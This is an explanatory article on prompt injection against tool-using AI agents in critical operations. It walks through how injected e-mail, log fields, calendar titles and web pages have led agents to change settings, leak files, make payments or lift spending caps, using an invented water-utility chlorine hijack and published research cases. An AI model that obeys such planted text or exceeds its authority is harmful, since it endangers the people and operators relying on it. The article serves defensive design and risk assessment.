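# Prompt injection in AI agents that run critical operations: external enforcement and fallback design

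## How text that an agent reads can become an action it takes

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. Someone without authority places text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. If the software only answers questions, the attack produces a wrong answer. An agent is a language model that uses tools to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, so the attack can make it send an e-mail, make a payment or change a setting on a machine.

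AI agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, according to guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Because agents are already used where mistakes can have serious consequences, despite this advice, people who run or inspect these systems need to know how a sentence in an email can become a command to a machine.

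### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a valve or send a message by itself. Ordinary software around the model does that, and it runs in a loop:

1. The software assembles the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it chooses its next step. The context holds the operator's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever the agent has read or done so far.
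2. The model proposes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its details, such as a recipient and a message.
3. The software carries out the call, using the accounts and permissions that the operator has given the agent.
4. The software adds the result to the context and returns to the first step. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

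*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the same cycle into six steps, because it lists receiving the prompts, an optional search of a document store and optional written reasoning as separate steps.

The problem arises at the fourth step, because the result of a tool call is often text that a stranger wrote. When the agent opens a web page, for example, the page goes into its context. A conventional program can keep commands and data in separate channels, but an agent holds everything in one context. Wang and colleagues point out that the markers between parts of that context do not stop the model from processing the whole as a single sequence. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a loop in which the model's output becomes a command, the outcome of the command becomes new input, and hostile text anywhere in that input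 can steer the next command.

Which parts of the context count as trusted is partly a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and the results of tool calls as untrusted. They put document stores and training data in between, since most studies assume that nobody has tampered with them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and counts everything beyond the system prompt and the user's own words as untrusted, including files, the agent's saved memory and the output of other agents. The stricter classification is the better starting point for an operation that can hurt people. Untrusted text here means any text in the context that someone other than the operator or the authorised user could have written or altered. This includes a maintenance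 manual in a shared folder if a contractor can edit it.

### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside had shown that a sentence inside a text for translation could make the model GPT-3 abandon the translation and print something else. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an entry in a web form as a command. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) then showed that the attacker need not be the user, because text planted in material that an application retrieves could change what the application does and which other services it calls. The researchers demonstrated this on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built.

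In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the agent and types the text into its input. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the agent reads while working. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an indirect case in which a recruiter's software has a model score each CV. One applicant hides a line in their CV that the model treats as an instruction to approve the application. The applicant can do this without an account on the recruiter's system.

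Greshake and colleagues divide the indirect routes further. An attacker can leave text on a web page or in a code library for an agent to fetch, or e-mail it directly to the agent. In an intermediate case, a user copies a passage from a website and pastes it into the agent's input without noticing what else it contains. The text then arrives in the user's turn although a stranger wrote it, so the turn is only a rough guide to authorship, which is what matters for security. Narisetty and colleagues treat the user's turn as trustworthy but concede that this assumption can fail for such reasons.

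Indirect injection is usually the larger worry for an agent in a control room, because the agent has only a few users, all of them employees who log in, but many outside correspondents. If injected text leads the agent to attempt an action, that counts as a hijack even if something outside the model blocks the action.

### Jailbreaks and ordinary mistakes

Willison (2025), in a March 2024 entry in the running series *Prompt injection*, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Jailbreaking tries to get past the safety rules built into the model, typically so that the user can get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Prompt injection targets an application, and it requires that the application combine trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. The two overlap, since an attacker can inject a jailbreak, and NIST classes both jailbreaks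 and direct injections as direct prompting attacks.

Willison warns against buying a detector trained on jailbreaks and expecting it to catch injections. A jailbreak is usually a request for something objectionable, while an injection may be a request for something the agent does every day, such as forwarding a sales report, that would be fine if the right person made it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to stop such injections.

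Agents also do the wrong thing when no one is attacking them. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers an agent that uses a web browser on a user's behalf, divides the risks into harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and attacks by websites. To estimate how often the model makes mistakes, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an e-mail to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Operator dates from January 2025, so the rate is a poor guide to current models, but these kinds of error are familiar from office work.

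An incomplete goal can lead to a subtler mistake. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots.

Mistakes and hijacks can end in the same tool call, and limiting what the agent can do helps against both. However, an operator who watches an agent for three months learns something about how often it makes mistakes, because they turn up in normal work, but very little about injection if nobody attacked during that time. An attacker also chooses the action and the moment, and can repeat whatever worked.

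### The confused deputy

Computer security named the underlying pattern long before language models existed. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the system directory where the statistics were stored. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the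 write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, although the customer was not. The operating system could check the compiler's permission but not on whose behalf it was writing, so the incident required no break-in or malfunction. The compiler, in Hardy's words, "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". Hardy also considered the obvious patches and found them inadequate. A rule against writing to the system directory would block people with legitimate reasons to write there, and a rule protecting the billing file by name would leave every other sensitive file exposed.

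An agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has permissions from its operator, and it receives requests, or text that looks like a request, from anyone whose writing reaches its context. The Australian guidance describes a direct version, in which an insider asks a software-patching agent to delete the firewall logs while it installs patches. The agent complies because it has permission to delete the logs, even though the insider does not.

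Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler by changing how its code handled file names, but a language model has no fixed place where data stops and instructions begin. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects the risk to remain after every mitigation. He advises operators to estimate the damage by assuming that an attacker can use the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be.

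### Critical operations

An operation is critical if interrupting it or performing it wrongly would seriously harm people, property or an essential service. Examples include water treatment, a bank's payment system and the servers behind an emergency call centre. Whether an agent is part of a critical operation depends on what its tools can reach, not on its job description. An agent bought to sort mail is part of one if any of its tools can reach a water plant's dosing equipment.

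A person who reads a wrong sentence in a chat can doubt it, check it or ignore it before it does any harm, but no one reads an agent's tool call before it runs unless someone designs that step into the system. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that injection in an agent with tools is an authorization problem and no longer a content problem. For example, a polite e-mail can cause a transfer that its sender had no right to order, and a filter for offensive or dangerous language would not flag it.

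Actions are also harder to undo than chat answers, which a user can ask for again. Restarting a server drops the connections it was handling, and treated water can't be brought back once it leaves the plant. Because the agent acts under a valid account, its entries in the audit log look legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this delays detection.

Removing an agent's tools reduces the danger but does not eliminate it. Greshake and colleagues found that injected text could make a model misreport the documents and search results it was summarising. An engineer who trusts a false summary may silence an alarm just as the attacker intended, although the engineer has a chance to notice the error first.

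### A water utility's agent

This example and its figures are invented. A water utility runs an operations agent that reads equipment alarms, maintenance tickets and supplier e-mail. It receives about 3,000 messages a month from outside the utility. The agent can read telemetry (live measurements from pumps and sensors), open work orders, send e-mail, restart servers and change the chlorine target, which is the concentration the dosing equipment is set to maintain in water leaving the plant. The target is normally 1.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L), and the permitted range is 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L. Chlorine keeps microbes from surviving in the pipes, so setting the target too low leaves everyone downstream less protected.

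One morning the shift supervisor asks the agent to check the night's supplier e-mail and open work orders for anything that affects deliveries. The software assembles the context from the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the supervisor's request and twelve messages. An attacker has taken over the mail account of a firm that supplies dosing pumps and sent one of the twelve messages from the firm's real address. The first paragraph of that message reports a late shipment. Further down, a passage written like a service notice describes a chlorine target of 0.6 mg/L as necessary until the part arrives.

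On the first pass through the loop, the model proposes a work order for the late shipment, as the supervisor wanted. The software opens it and adds the confirmation to the context. On the second pass, the model proposes to read the telemetry for the chlorine equipment. The software does so and adds the current target, 1.0, to the context. The attacker did not have to script this step. Greshake and colleagues had already observed in 2023 models that an injected goal could be enough and that the model might work out the steps towards it.

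The hijack occurs on the third pass, when the model proposes a tool call that changes the chlorine target to 0.6 mg/L. The supplier has no authority over dosing and the supervisor didn't ask for the change, but the agent has the permission, as the compiler did at Tymshare. The model's safety training would not lead it to refuse the request, since operators do adjust the target. The value is also within the permitted range of 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L, so a simple limit check would let it through.

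So far the water is unchanged, because the model has only produced text. What happens next depends on the software that receives the call and on whether there is a monitor, a component outside the model that can refuse the call, between the model and that software. Without a monitor, the software passes the new target to the dosing equipment and adds a success message to the model's context. The chlorine level falls towards 0.6. An alarm that compares the measured level with the target does not go off, because the two match, and the agent moves on to the next supplier's message.

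## Tracing which outside text can trigger which actions

The hijack at the water utility was possible because a supplier's e-mail could influence the chlorine target through the agent. Nobody at the utility chose to let suppliers influence dosing. One person connected the agent to the mailbox and another gave it the dosing tool, and together these decisions created the path. An operator can look for such paths before the agent goes into service, and four documented cases show what to look for. In each, it helps to ask who could write the text, how the agent came to read it, what the agent did, which check was missing and what the effect was.

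### Error logs that steered a repair agent

Some companies use agents to find and repair faults in their computer systems, a practice known as AIOps (AI for IT operations). An alert starts the agent, which reads the system's telemetry (logs, performance measurements and records of how requests pass between services), settles on a cause, and proposes a repair or carries it out. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), tested whether an outsider with no account and no inside knowledge could choose the repair.

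Anyone who could reach the system's public website could write the text. When a visitor requests a page that does not exist, the web server logs the error, usually with the requested address and details from the visitor's browser. An attacker can fill those fields with sentences. The researchers' software explored each site and sent faulty requests to the entry points it found. On one test application, a social network, 120 requests left the attacker's text in 29 telemetry entries. The burst of errors also set off the alert that started the agent, so the attacker controlled when it ran.

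The injected text contained a plausible but false explanation of the errors and a matching repair, without any instruction to abandon the task. The agent usually adopted both. Depending on the trial, the repair added an attacker-controlled software source, downgraded a service to a version with known flaws, or weakened a security setting.

Pasquini and colleagues tested every combination of two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), three test applications and the three harmful repairs, running each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. A trial counted as a success if the agent's repair matched the attacker's, whether the agent would apply it or hand it to an engineer. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no errors.

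Both models are now old, so the rate is no guide to current agents, but the differences within the experiment are more useful. Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o. The application mattered about as much. Attacks succeeded 97% of the time on the social network but 82% on a hotel booking system, where outside text reached the agent only inside web addresses and was garbled by their encoding.

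An engineer who reviews the proposed repair may miss the attack, because the agents often added true details of their own to the attacker's false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software. These details made the diagnosis look like the work of someone who had examined the system.

Nothing separated the parts of a log entry that the company's software wrote from the parts that a visitor filled in. AIOpsShield, the researchers' proposed defence, adds that separation. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends requests containing a harmless marker and searches the telemetry for it to find which fields outsiders can fill. From then on, software replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as a numbered user name, before the agent reads the entry. This removes little that the agent needs, because repair work seldom depends on what a visitor typed.

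The researchers repeated their attacks against this defence and none succeeded, but they had not redesigned the attacks to get around it. They acknowledge that the defence can miss a field or fail on logs without a regular structure. It also doesn't protect against text that arrives by another route, such as a malicious tool. They ran all their tests in isolated systems.

### An e-mail that leaked internal files

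Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal those files, and they named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure.

Anyone who could e-mail an employee could write the text. Copilot read it later, when the employee asked a question and the search for relevant material returned the attacker's message along with internal documents. Copilot then wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included confidential information. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, and the request for it carried the information to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click anything or even open the message.

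Microsoft had three checks, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier meant to detect injections passed the message because the message read like an ordinary business request to a human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. A browser rule blocked images from unknown sites but allowed them from a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. All three checks were designed to recognise bad text or bad links, and none prevented an outside sender's message from controlling what Copilot did with internal files.

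Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" fairly describes the product, which more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024, but Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

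In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, the request carrying the stolen data came from the provider's servers, so the victim's own network monitoring might never have recorded it.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, e-mails and shared documents. An attacker needed only the user's e-mail address to send an invitation, although some calendar settings would keep strangers' invitations off the calendar. The injected text was in the event's title. Gemini read it when the user asked about upcoming meetings, and acted on it when the user next said something ordinary, such as "thanks". In separate trials, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights.

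Gemini used separate agents for the calendar and for home devices, and Google allowed only a coordinating model to start either of them. This barrier should have helped, but the calendar agent's output, including the attacker's event title, went back to the coordinator as text. The coordinator then started the home agent, as it was permitted to do. The barrier failed because it restricted which component could make the call without checking whose words had prompted it.

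Asking the user to confirm before the windows moved would have exposed the attack. After the researchers reported their findings in February 2025, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, tightened its handling of links and improved detection. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of them working. The effects were physical but limited to the researchers' own accounts and homes.

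### Web pages that ask agents to pay

The fourth case involved real attackers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns on the live web aimed at AI agents. In one, the attackers published a page that posed as the documentation for a programming library. Anyone can publish such a page, and the attackers had pushed theirs up the search results, where an agent looking for help with a coding error might find it. They used text hidden from human visitors to instruct the agent to buy a worthless $3 licence key with cryptocurrency.

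Zscaler tested its own agent on the page in a sandbox, using 26 different models. The agent made the payment with four of them. It lacked a check on the recipient, and no user had approved a payment to that wallet.

Other companies have found similar pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes two found by Forcepoint researchers. One contained a complete PayPal transaction for an agent to carry out, and the other steered agents towards a donation page on the payment service Stripe. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also lists unauthorised transactions among the aims of live pages. These pages show that people are attempting such attacks, but no confirmed loss from any of them appears to be public.

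### Attempts, demonstrations and damage

The harms in these cases fall into four kinds. In a wrong action, the agent changes something it should not have, such as a software version, a window or a bank balance. In a data leak, it passes information to someone who should not have it. In a false report, it misleads the person relying on it. For example, Zscaler's second campaign used a fake copy of a cryptocurrency site, and two models judged the copy genuine when they had no trusted reference to compare it with. The fourth kind is halted work, where the agent stops doing its job. Google searched the public web and found a page that lured AI readers to another page whose text never finished loading. An agent stuck there might be harmless in an office, but if it monitors alarms, someone else has to notice that it has stopped.

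Three of the four cases are demonstrations by researchers, and the fourth is a set of real attempts without a proven loss. Wider surveys of the web show a similar pattern. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Many came from a few recurring templates, and the injections' aims included protecting a site's content, detecting bots and improving someone's reputation. The 13 models tested seldom complied in 5,200 controlled trials. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models given the page as plain text.

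Google's search found mostly pranks, attempts to improve search rankings and efforts to keep AI systems away. The malicious injections were few and crude, but their number grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42 is more pessimistic and writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, although it grades attacks by the attacker's intent rather than the outcome. Its most striking find was a scam advertisement with hidden text for an AI reviewer, but it knew of no confirmed success against such a reviewer.

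All these surveys cover public web pages, but a water utility's agent reads mail, tickets and alarms, which outside researchers cannot search. There are signs that attackers are interested in mailboxes too. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a fraud that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The attackers sent fake invoices for around $88,000, typically to financial controllers, and hid text in the messages for any agent that might read them. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose.

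The invoice fraud is the closest public case to an attack on financial operations, and no public evidence shows that an agent paid. The other financial examples are tests. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (2026), by Vissers and Van hamme of the security company Blue41, describes a €0.02 bank transfer with injected text in its description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a convincing phishing message. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tricked agents into transferring users' money, and that nine of the ten frontier models they tested bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps.

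Public reporting up to early December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case of injected text causing harm through an agent in an industrial plant, a hospital or a bank. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare or usually fail, but it is weaker than it would be for an older kind of attack, because few agents have controlled critical equipment for long, a hijacked agent leaves valid-looking log entries, and a company that discovers a hijack may not announce it. An operator therefore cannot estimate the chance of an attack from past losses, but can more easily establish how outside text could reach a particular agent.

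### The source-to-action table

The first step is to list everything that can enter the agent's context, along with the least trusted person who can write to each source. For the utility's mailbox, that is anyone who knows the address, not just suppliers.

A list of outside inputs drawn up in a meeting will have gaps. The marker that Pasquini and colleagues use to set up their defence can also help find those gaps. Staff put a unique, harmless string into every input that outsiders can reach, including web forms, e-mails, tickets and file names, and then search everything the agent reads. An attacker's text could reach any place where the string appears. The search should include altered copies, since software may change capital letters or encode the text before the agent reads it.

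A second list gives each tool's worst effect and whether staff could undo it. Nassi and colleagues score an attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy effects separately and use the highest score, which is sensible because an average can hide a severe effect. They rate an opened window as a minor operational problem, since the user can close it, but a severe safety problem, since a burglar may already have come in. The list should likewise count an action as reversible only if staff can undo its consequences, because an operator can usually change the setting back in seconds.

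A source connects to a tool if text from the source can be in the agent's context while the agent can call the tool. The utility's agent has a single context and always has all its tools, so every source connects to every tool. Because marking every connection would be little help, the table below shows whether the job needs each one, that is, whether the utility wants information from that source to lead to that action. Reading telemetry has no column because reading changes nothing by itself, but what the agent reads is listed among the sources. The example is invented.

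| Text source, and who can write to it | Open a work order | Send an e-mail | Restart a server | Change the chlorine target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Worst effect* | A wasted visit | Leaked data or a false notice | Alarms offline for several minutes | Under-treated water in the pipes |
| *Can staff undo it?* | Yes | No | Not the outage | Not once water leaves the plant |
| Supplier e-mail: anyone | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
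| Maintenance tickets: staff and contractors | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Alarms and telemetry: equipment, and visitors to the customer website through its error messages | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Agent's saved notes: the agent, and so anyone whose text it has read | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Tool descriptions: software vendors | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

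The job needs nine of the 20 connections. The other 11 exist only because the utility put everything into one agent, and it could cut them without losing anything it wanted. The attacker used one of these 11, the path from supplier e-mail to the chlorine target.

In the row for alarms and telemetry, the connection to the chlorine target looks legitimate because dosing has to respond to sensor readings. But the same feed carries error messages from the website where customers pay their bills, and those messages can contain whatever a visitor typed. Someone with no relationship to the utility could therefore try to influence the chlorine level through the website, much as in the AIOps experiment. Splitting the row into sensor readings and error messages shows that only the readings, which are numbers, need to reach the dosing tool. A false reading could still cause harm, but that is a familiar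 problem in plant control and can occur without a language model.

The table gives designers a list of connections to remove and shows which of the remaining ones link an untrusted writer to a tool that can do serious harm. It does not show how likely an attack is or block one.

### Two quick tests and what they miss

Reviewers who have only minutes often use one of two shorter tests. One is the "lethal trifecta", which Willison proposed in June 2025. An agent is in danger if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, because an attacker can then make it find the data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three stops the theft. EchoLeak met all three conditions: Copilot could see the employee's files, it read the attacker's e-mail, and the image request carried the data out.

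The utility's agent also has all three, so the test flags it, but only as a data-theft risk. If the engineers respond by removing the e-mail tool and every other route by which data could leave, the agent will pass. The supplier's message can still change the chlorine target, because that attack doesn't depend on stealing data or sending anything out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, covers wrong actions as well as leaks. It says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change the state of something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The utility's agent breaks the rule partly because it can change a chlorine target, which counts as a change of state.

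Much still depends on how a reviewer interprets the rule's wording. Someone who takes "sensitive" to mean "confidential" may decide that a dosing controller is not a sensitive system because it holds no secrets. An agent that read supplier e-mail and controlled only that equipment would then have just two of the rule's properties and would pass. Soon after the rule appeared, Willison raised the related objection that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. A plant can prevent this misreading by counting every system that can hurt someone as sensitive.

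The rule is also pass-or-fail, whereas the table gives degrees. Opening a work order and changing the chlorine target both count as changes of state, although a mistaken work order wastes a visit and a wrong chlorine target affects a town's water. An agent that can only read and report passes however untrustworthy its sources are, because it cannot change anything. Meta acknowledged that the rule does not protect against misinformation in an agent's answers, which it classed among the less serious outcomes. In a control room, a false report that a pump is healthy may be as dangerous as a wrong command to the pump.

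Both tests take only a few minutes and are good at catching dangerous designs early. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a design is safe when the agent's tools control equipment.

### Sources that people leave out

The table covers only the sources that people list, and they tend to list what they think of as messages, such as e-mails, documents and web pages. Four other sources are easy to forget.

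Logs look machine-generated, and Pasquini and colleagues note that earlier research on AIOps agents assumed telemetry was trustworthy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) now treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to. The same applies to any data field that an outsider fills in, such as the description of the two-cent bank transfer, because the model receives it as text, just as it would a message from a stranger.

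Many agents save notes and load them again in later sessions, so an attack in one session can take effect in another. Nassi and colleagues describe how injected text that first affects a single conversation can then alter Gemini's permanent store of facts about the user, and so influence conversations in which the agent reads nothing hostile. Another researcher had already demonstrated this against Gemini. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory. In the table, a source and a tool can therefore be connected even if they are never used in the same session. At the utility, a supplier's message read in March could leave a note that affects dosing in May. Memory also weakens the Rule of Two, which counts properties session by session.

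Outside vendors often write the tool descriptions that agents read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers publish malicious tools with names similar to those of legitimate ones. A tool can also return instructions to the model along with its results. If an operator approves a tool once and lets the vendor update it, the vendor can keep putting new text in the model's context without another review.

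Messages from other agents can contain an attacker's text, even though they seem trustworthy because they come from inside the organisation. The Gemini attack worked because the coordinator accepted the calendar agent's output, which included the attacker's text. In an invented example from the Australian agency and its partners, several agents come to rely on a procurement agent's output, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool in that agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. A safe way to fill in the table is to list everyone who can write to anything an agent reads as a possible writer of that agent's messages. This keeps the table accurate, though the list grows quickly.

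People also miss injections that are hidden from view. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of the web injections in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata, and site owners had used styling to hide many of the rest. The fake invoices also contained hidden text. An employee who opens a page or message to check it may see something quite different from what the agent receives, so the marker search should run on the raw text.

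Finally, the table goes out of date when someone adds a data feed, a vendor changes a tool, or a second agent starts sending summaries to the first. In the procurement example, the organisation had checked the agent's permissions only once, when it put the agent into service.

### Whether the agent should have the tool

Once the table is complete, the first decision is whether the agent should have a given tool at all, before considering filters or approvals. Removing a tool removes its whole column, including connections that nobody noticed, and works regardless of what the attacker writes or which model the agent uses. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that the impact of an attack grows with the agent's privileges.

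The most cautious official guidance is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners issued in April 2026. Six agencies from five countries wrote it, including two American agencies. They say organisations should limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also say organisations should ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a simpler solution may carry less risk and some tasks are not worth doing at all. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

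The case for this position is that prompt injection has no permanent fix. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from, and Google has more resources to work on it than any water utility does.

The agencies set no threshold for "low-risk" in their guidance, although they recommend sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also explain how to handle high-stakes actions, which should require a person's approval, and how to increase an agent's autonomy in stages. An operator who kept agents strictly to low-risk work would have little use for that advice. The most natural reading is that operators should start with low-risk work, and must justify each step beyond it and add controls. The guidance is not law, but an operator who ignores it and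 has an accident will find it hard to justify that decision.

By this standard, the utility's work-order tool is acceptable and the chlorine tool is not. But in the invented example, the utility changes the chlorine target about 40 times a month, mostly at night, when one operator covers three plants and may be slow to respond to a change in the river water. If the changes came only twice a month, in working hours, a person should make them. With 40, the managers decide to keep the tool, against the agencies' advice. They remove the saved notes, which the job did not need, and accept that the safety of the water must no longer depend on the model recognising a false instruction.

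## Why instructions in the prompt cannot serve as the control

The water utility's managers have accepted that the water's safety must not depend on the model detecting a false instruction. They could add a sentence to the system prompt that forbids the agent to change the chlorine target in response to supplier e-mail. This is worth doing, since it takes a minute and might well have stopped the attack described earlier. But the utility cannot rely on it to prevent the harm, because of how a language model processes its context.

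### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The whole context, including the markers between its parts, reaches the model as one sequence, and the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation. David C writes that in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". A tool call is produced the same way, and no component inside the model checks which part of the sequence had the authority to order it.

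Models usually follow their system prompts because developers train them to. Training makes responses that follow the system prompt more likely but does not guarantee them. The model processes an injected passage in the same sequence as the operator's rule, so both influence its response.

The markers do carry information, and someone who only writes an e-mail does not control them. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, could tell from the internal states of four open-weight models what kind of source a passage was marked as coming from, with 97.5 to 100% accuracy. The accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the markers, so the signal came from the formatting and did not show that the models had any notion of trust. The experiments also did not show that the models use this signal when they choose a tool call.

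### Why SQL injection has a cure

Security staff often compare prompt injection with its namesake, SQL injection. Suppose the utility's website lets customers find a bill by typing their surname. If the program pastes whatever they type straight into a command in SQL, the language databases use, a visitor can change the command by typing SQL instead of a surname.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first gives the database a command with an empty slot, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then supplies the surname separately, and the database treats it only as a value to look for. The structure is already fixed, so nothing the visitor types can become a command.

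The fix works because SQL has a grammar that marks exactly where a command ends and a value begins. Narisetty and colleagues see the same pattern in related flaws, such as buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program. Programmers solved these problems by changing the structure so that input could not act as a command, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input.

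English has no grammar that separates commands from data. A request can look like a statement, a question or a service notice, and an agent is supposed to act on some of what it reads. If a supplier writes that a pump will arrive on Thursday and that someone must sign for it, the utility wants the agent to open a work order. The message is both information and a request, so an agent that treated it only as data could not do its job.

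David C warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, which has a complete remedy, can mislead people into expecting a similar remedy that may never exist. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, and of products that claim to "stop" injection. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

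### How well models separate instructions from data

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure the problem. The model receives a task, some data to work on, and a short unrelated question called a probe. The probe is placed among the instructions in one run, where the model should answer it, and in the data in another, where the model should only process it. In one example, the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered the probe.

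They then calculated a separation score:

*separation score = probes answered among the instructions but not in the data ÷ all probes answered among the instructions*

For example, if a model answers 80 probes when they are placed in the instructions and still answers 60 of them when they are placed in the data, its score is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. A model that never treats data as instructions scores 100%.

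Zverev and colleagues tested nine models on 9,160 items, with the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's turn. Scores ranged from 13% to 73%. More capable models did not do better. GPT-4, for example, scored 21%, while GPT-3.5 scored 57%. The researchers suspect that stronger models are better at doing two tasks at once and therefore do both. They acknowledge that this set-up is harsh, because developers train models to respond to whatever is in the user's turn.

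The researchers therefore also told the models which text to obey. The prompt that worked best for GPT-4 put the task and the data in separate tags and prohibited the model from following instructions in the data. This raised GPT-4's score to 95%, but it still answered hundreds of probes in the data. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to create the test. The average score of the seven open models rose only from 38% to 53%.

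Further training raised the open models' average separation score to 96% but made them less useful. They answered 50% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 68%. All these models are now old and the probes were harmless, so the scores are weak evidence about attacks on a current agent. They do show that separation in these models was a matter of degree, and that improving it could make them worse at following legitimate instructions.

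A different model design can do better. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to that list if the token belongs to the data. The same word therefore has a different internal form depending on where the software got it, and an attacker cannot undo this by rewording the text.

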